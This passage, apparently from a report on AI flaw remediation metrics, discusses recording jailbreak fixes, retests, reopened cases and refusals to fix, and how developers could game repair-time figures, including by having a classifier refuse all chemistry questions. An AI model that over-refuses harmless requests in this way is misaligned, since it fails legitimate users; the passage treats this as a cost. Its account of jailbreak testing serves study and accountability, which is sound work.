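| Outcome | Fixed, rather than only mitigated, refused, merged with another report or still open |
| Retest | Held-back variants succeeded in 2 of 300 tries, down from 165; an independent tester ran both rounds |
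| Harm to legitimate use | Refusals of harmless test requests rose from 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Reopened | 14 May, after a model update; fixed again 18 May |

The last row considerably changes the estimate of how long users were exposed. The first repair took 17 days from the report and the second took 4, so users were exposed for 21 days if the flaw was absent in between, as the clean retest in April suggests. If a variant had kept working throughout, the first repair would have been incomplete, and users would have been exposed for the full 76 days from 3 March to 18 May. Without the reopening date, the record would show 17 days in either case.

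A record of AI flaws should list a developer's refusal to fix a flaw as a separate outcome. Project Zero's tables of closed reports can include ones the vendor marked "Won't Fix" or "Working as Intended". A Pixel flaw on its 2025 list has "N/A" instead of a fix date. Counting every closed report as fixed would misclassify this flaw, and excluding it would leave a refusal out of the data. The record should also give the reason for each refusal, so that readers can distinguish a false report from a real flaw that the developer decided to tolerate.

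Each severity level needs its own survival curve, provided there are enough cases. The curves should use the severity assigned when a flaw is first reported, so that a developer can't improve its figures for severe flaws by downgrading those that are slow to fix.

Publishing dates as well as durations lets readers catch mistakes. Project Zero's 2025 list gives a fix time of 98 days for a Pixel flaw reported on 3 December and fixed on 3 March, but those dates are 90 days apart. Under a 90-day deadline, the error makes a fix that was just in time look late.

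A developer with thousands of minor reports could publish only totals for those, including the number still open and how long they have been open. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed could require the full record for serious jailbreaks.

### Improving the figure without improving the system

The developer in the earlier example, with six closed flaws and four open ones, could lower its closed-case mean without changing its model, safeguards or staff. It could first count the 90-day flaw as closed on day 7, when staff blocked the original wording, which would cut the mean from 28.5 days to 14.7. If it then added 40 variants that its automated tests found and its staff blocked in a day each, the mean would fall to 2.8 days.

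A survival curve that included the four open flaws would still count against the developer, so the developer could relabel those flaws as expected behaviour and remove them. Each of these decisions might sound reasonable by itself, because blocking a known wording does help users, variants are real attacks, and some reports do describe expected behaviour.

A developer can influence its reported repair time even more by choosing which flaws to count. If a company counted only flaws that qualify for a CVE identifier under a policy like OpenAI's, it would leave out jailbreaks and hallucinations, and therefore most of the flaws that are hard to fix.

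When a developer finds a flaw itself, its staff could also wait to log it until they had a fix ready, which would make the recorded repair time almost zero. Outsiders would have no earlier email to compare with the log date. Logging flaws automatically when a test first fails would make this harder, though the developer would still control the logs.

Developers can also repair a flaw faster by blocking more legitimate requests. For example, a classifier that refused every chemistry question could stop a chemical weapons jailbreak within an hour. This would shorten the mean repair time, but chemistry students would switch to other products.

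An outside auditor could check for much of this with modest effort, for example by picking 20 closed cases at random, retesting each with new variants, and comparing the recorded dates with the original messages. If the flaw still appeared in five of the 20, roughly a quarter of the flaws the developer had marked as fixed would probably need reopening. The auditor should also sample refused and duplicate reports, since awkward cases are easiest to hide there. A developer that knew an audit was coming, but not which cases it would cover, would have much less to gain from closing cases early.

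Even an accurate repair time doesn't show how soon someone will find the next flaw. Suppose one developer fixes each jailbreak in 2 days, but someone finds another 4 days after each fix. Attackers then have a working jailbreak a third of the time. If a second developer takes 10 days to fix each jailbreak, but the next one appears only 90 days after the fix, attackers have one a tenth of the time, so the second developer's users are safer despite the slower repairs.

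Testers can estimate part of that missing figure by recording how long they need to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months, though the testers still broke every system they tried. Hours of expert effort don't convert directly into days until the next public jailbreak, because many people may be searching at once. But a developer that raised the search time from minutes to hours would have made real progress, even if its mean time to remediate stayed at two days.
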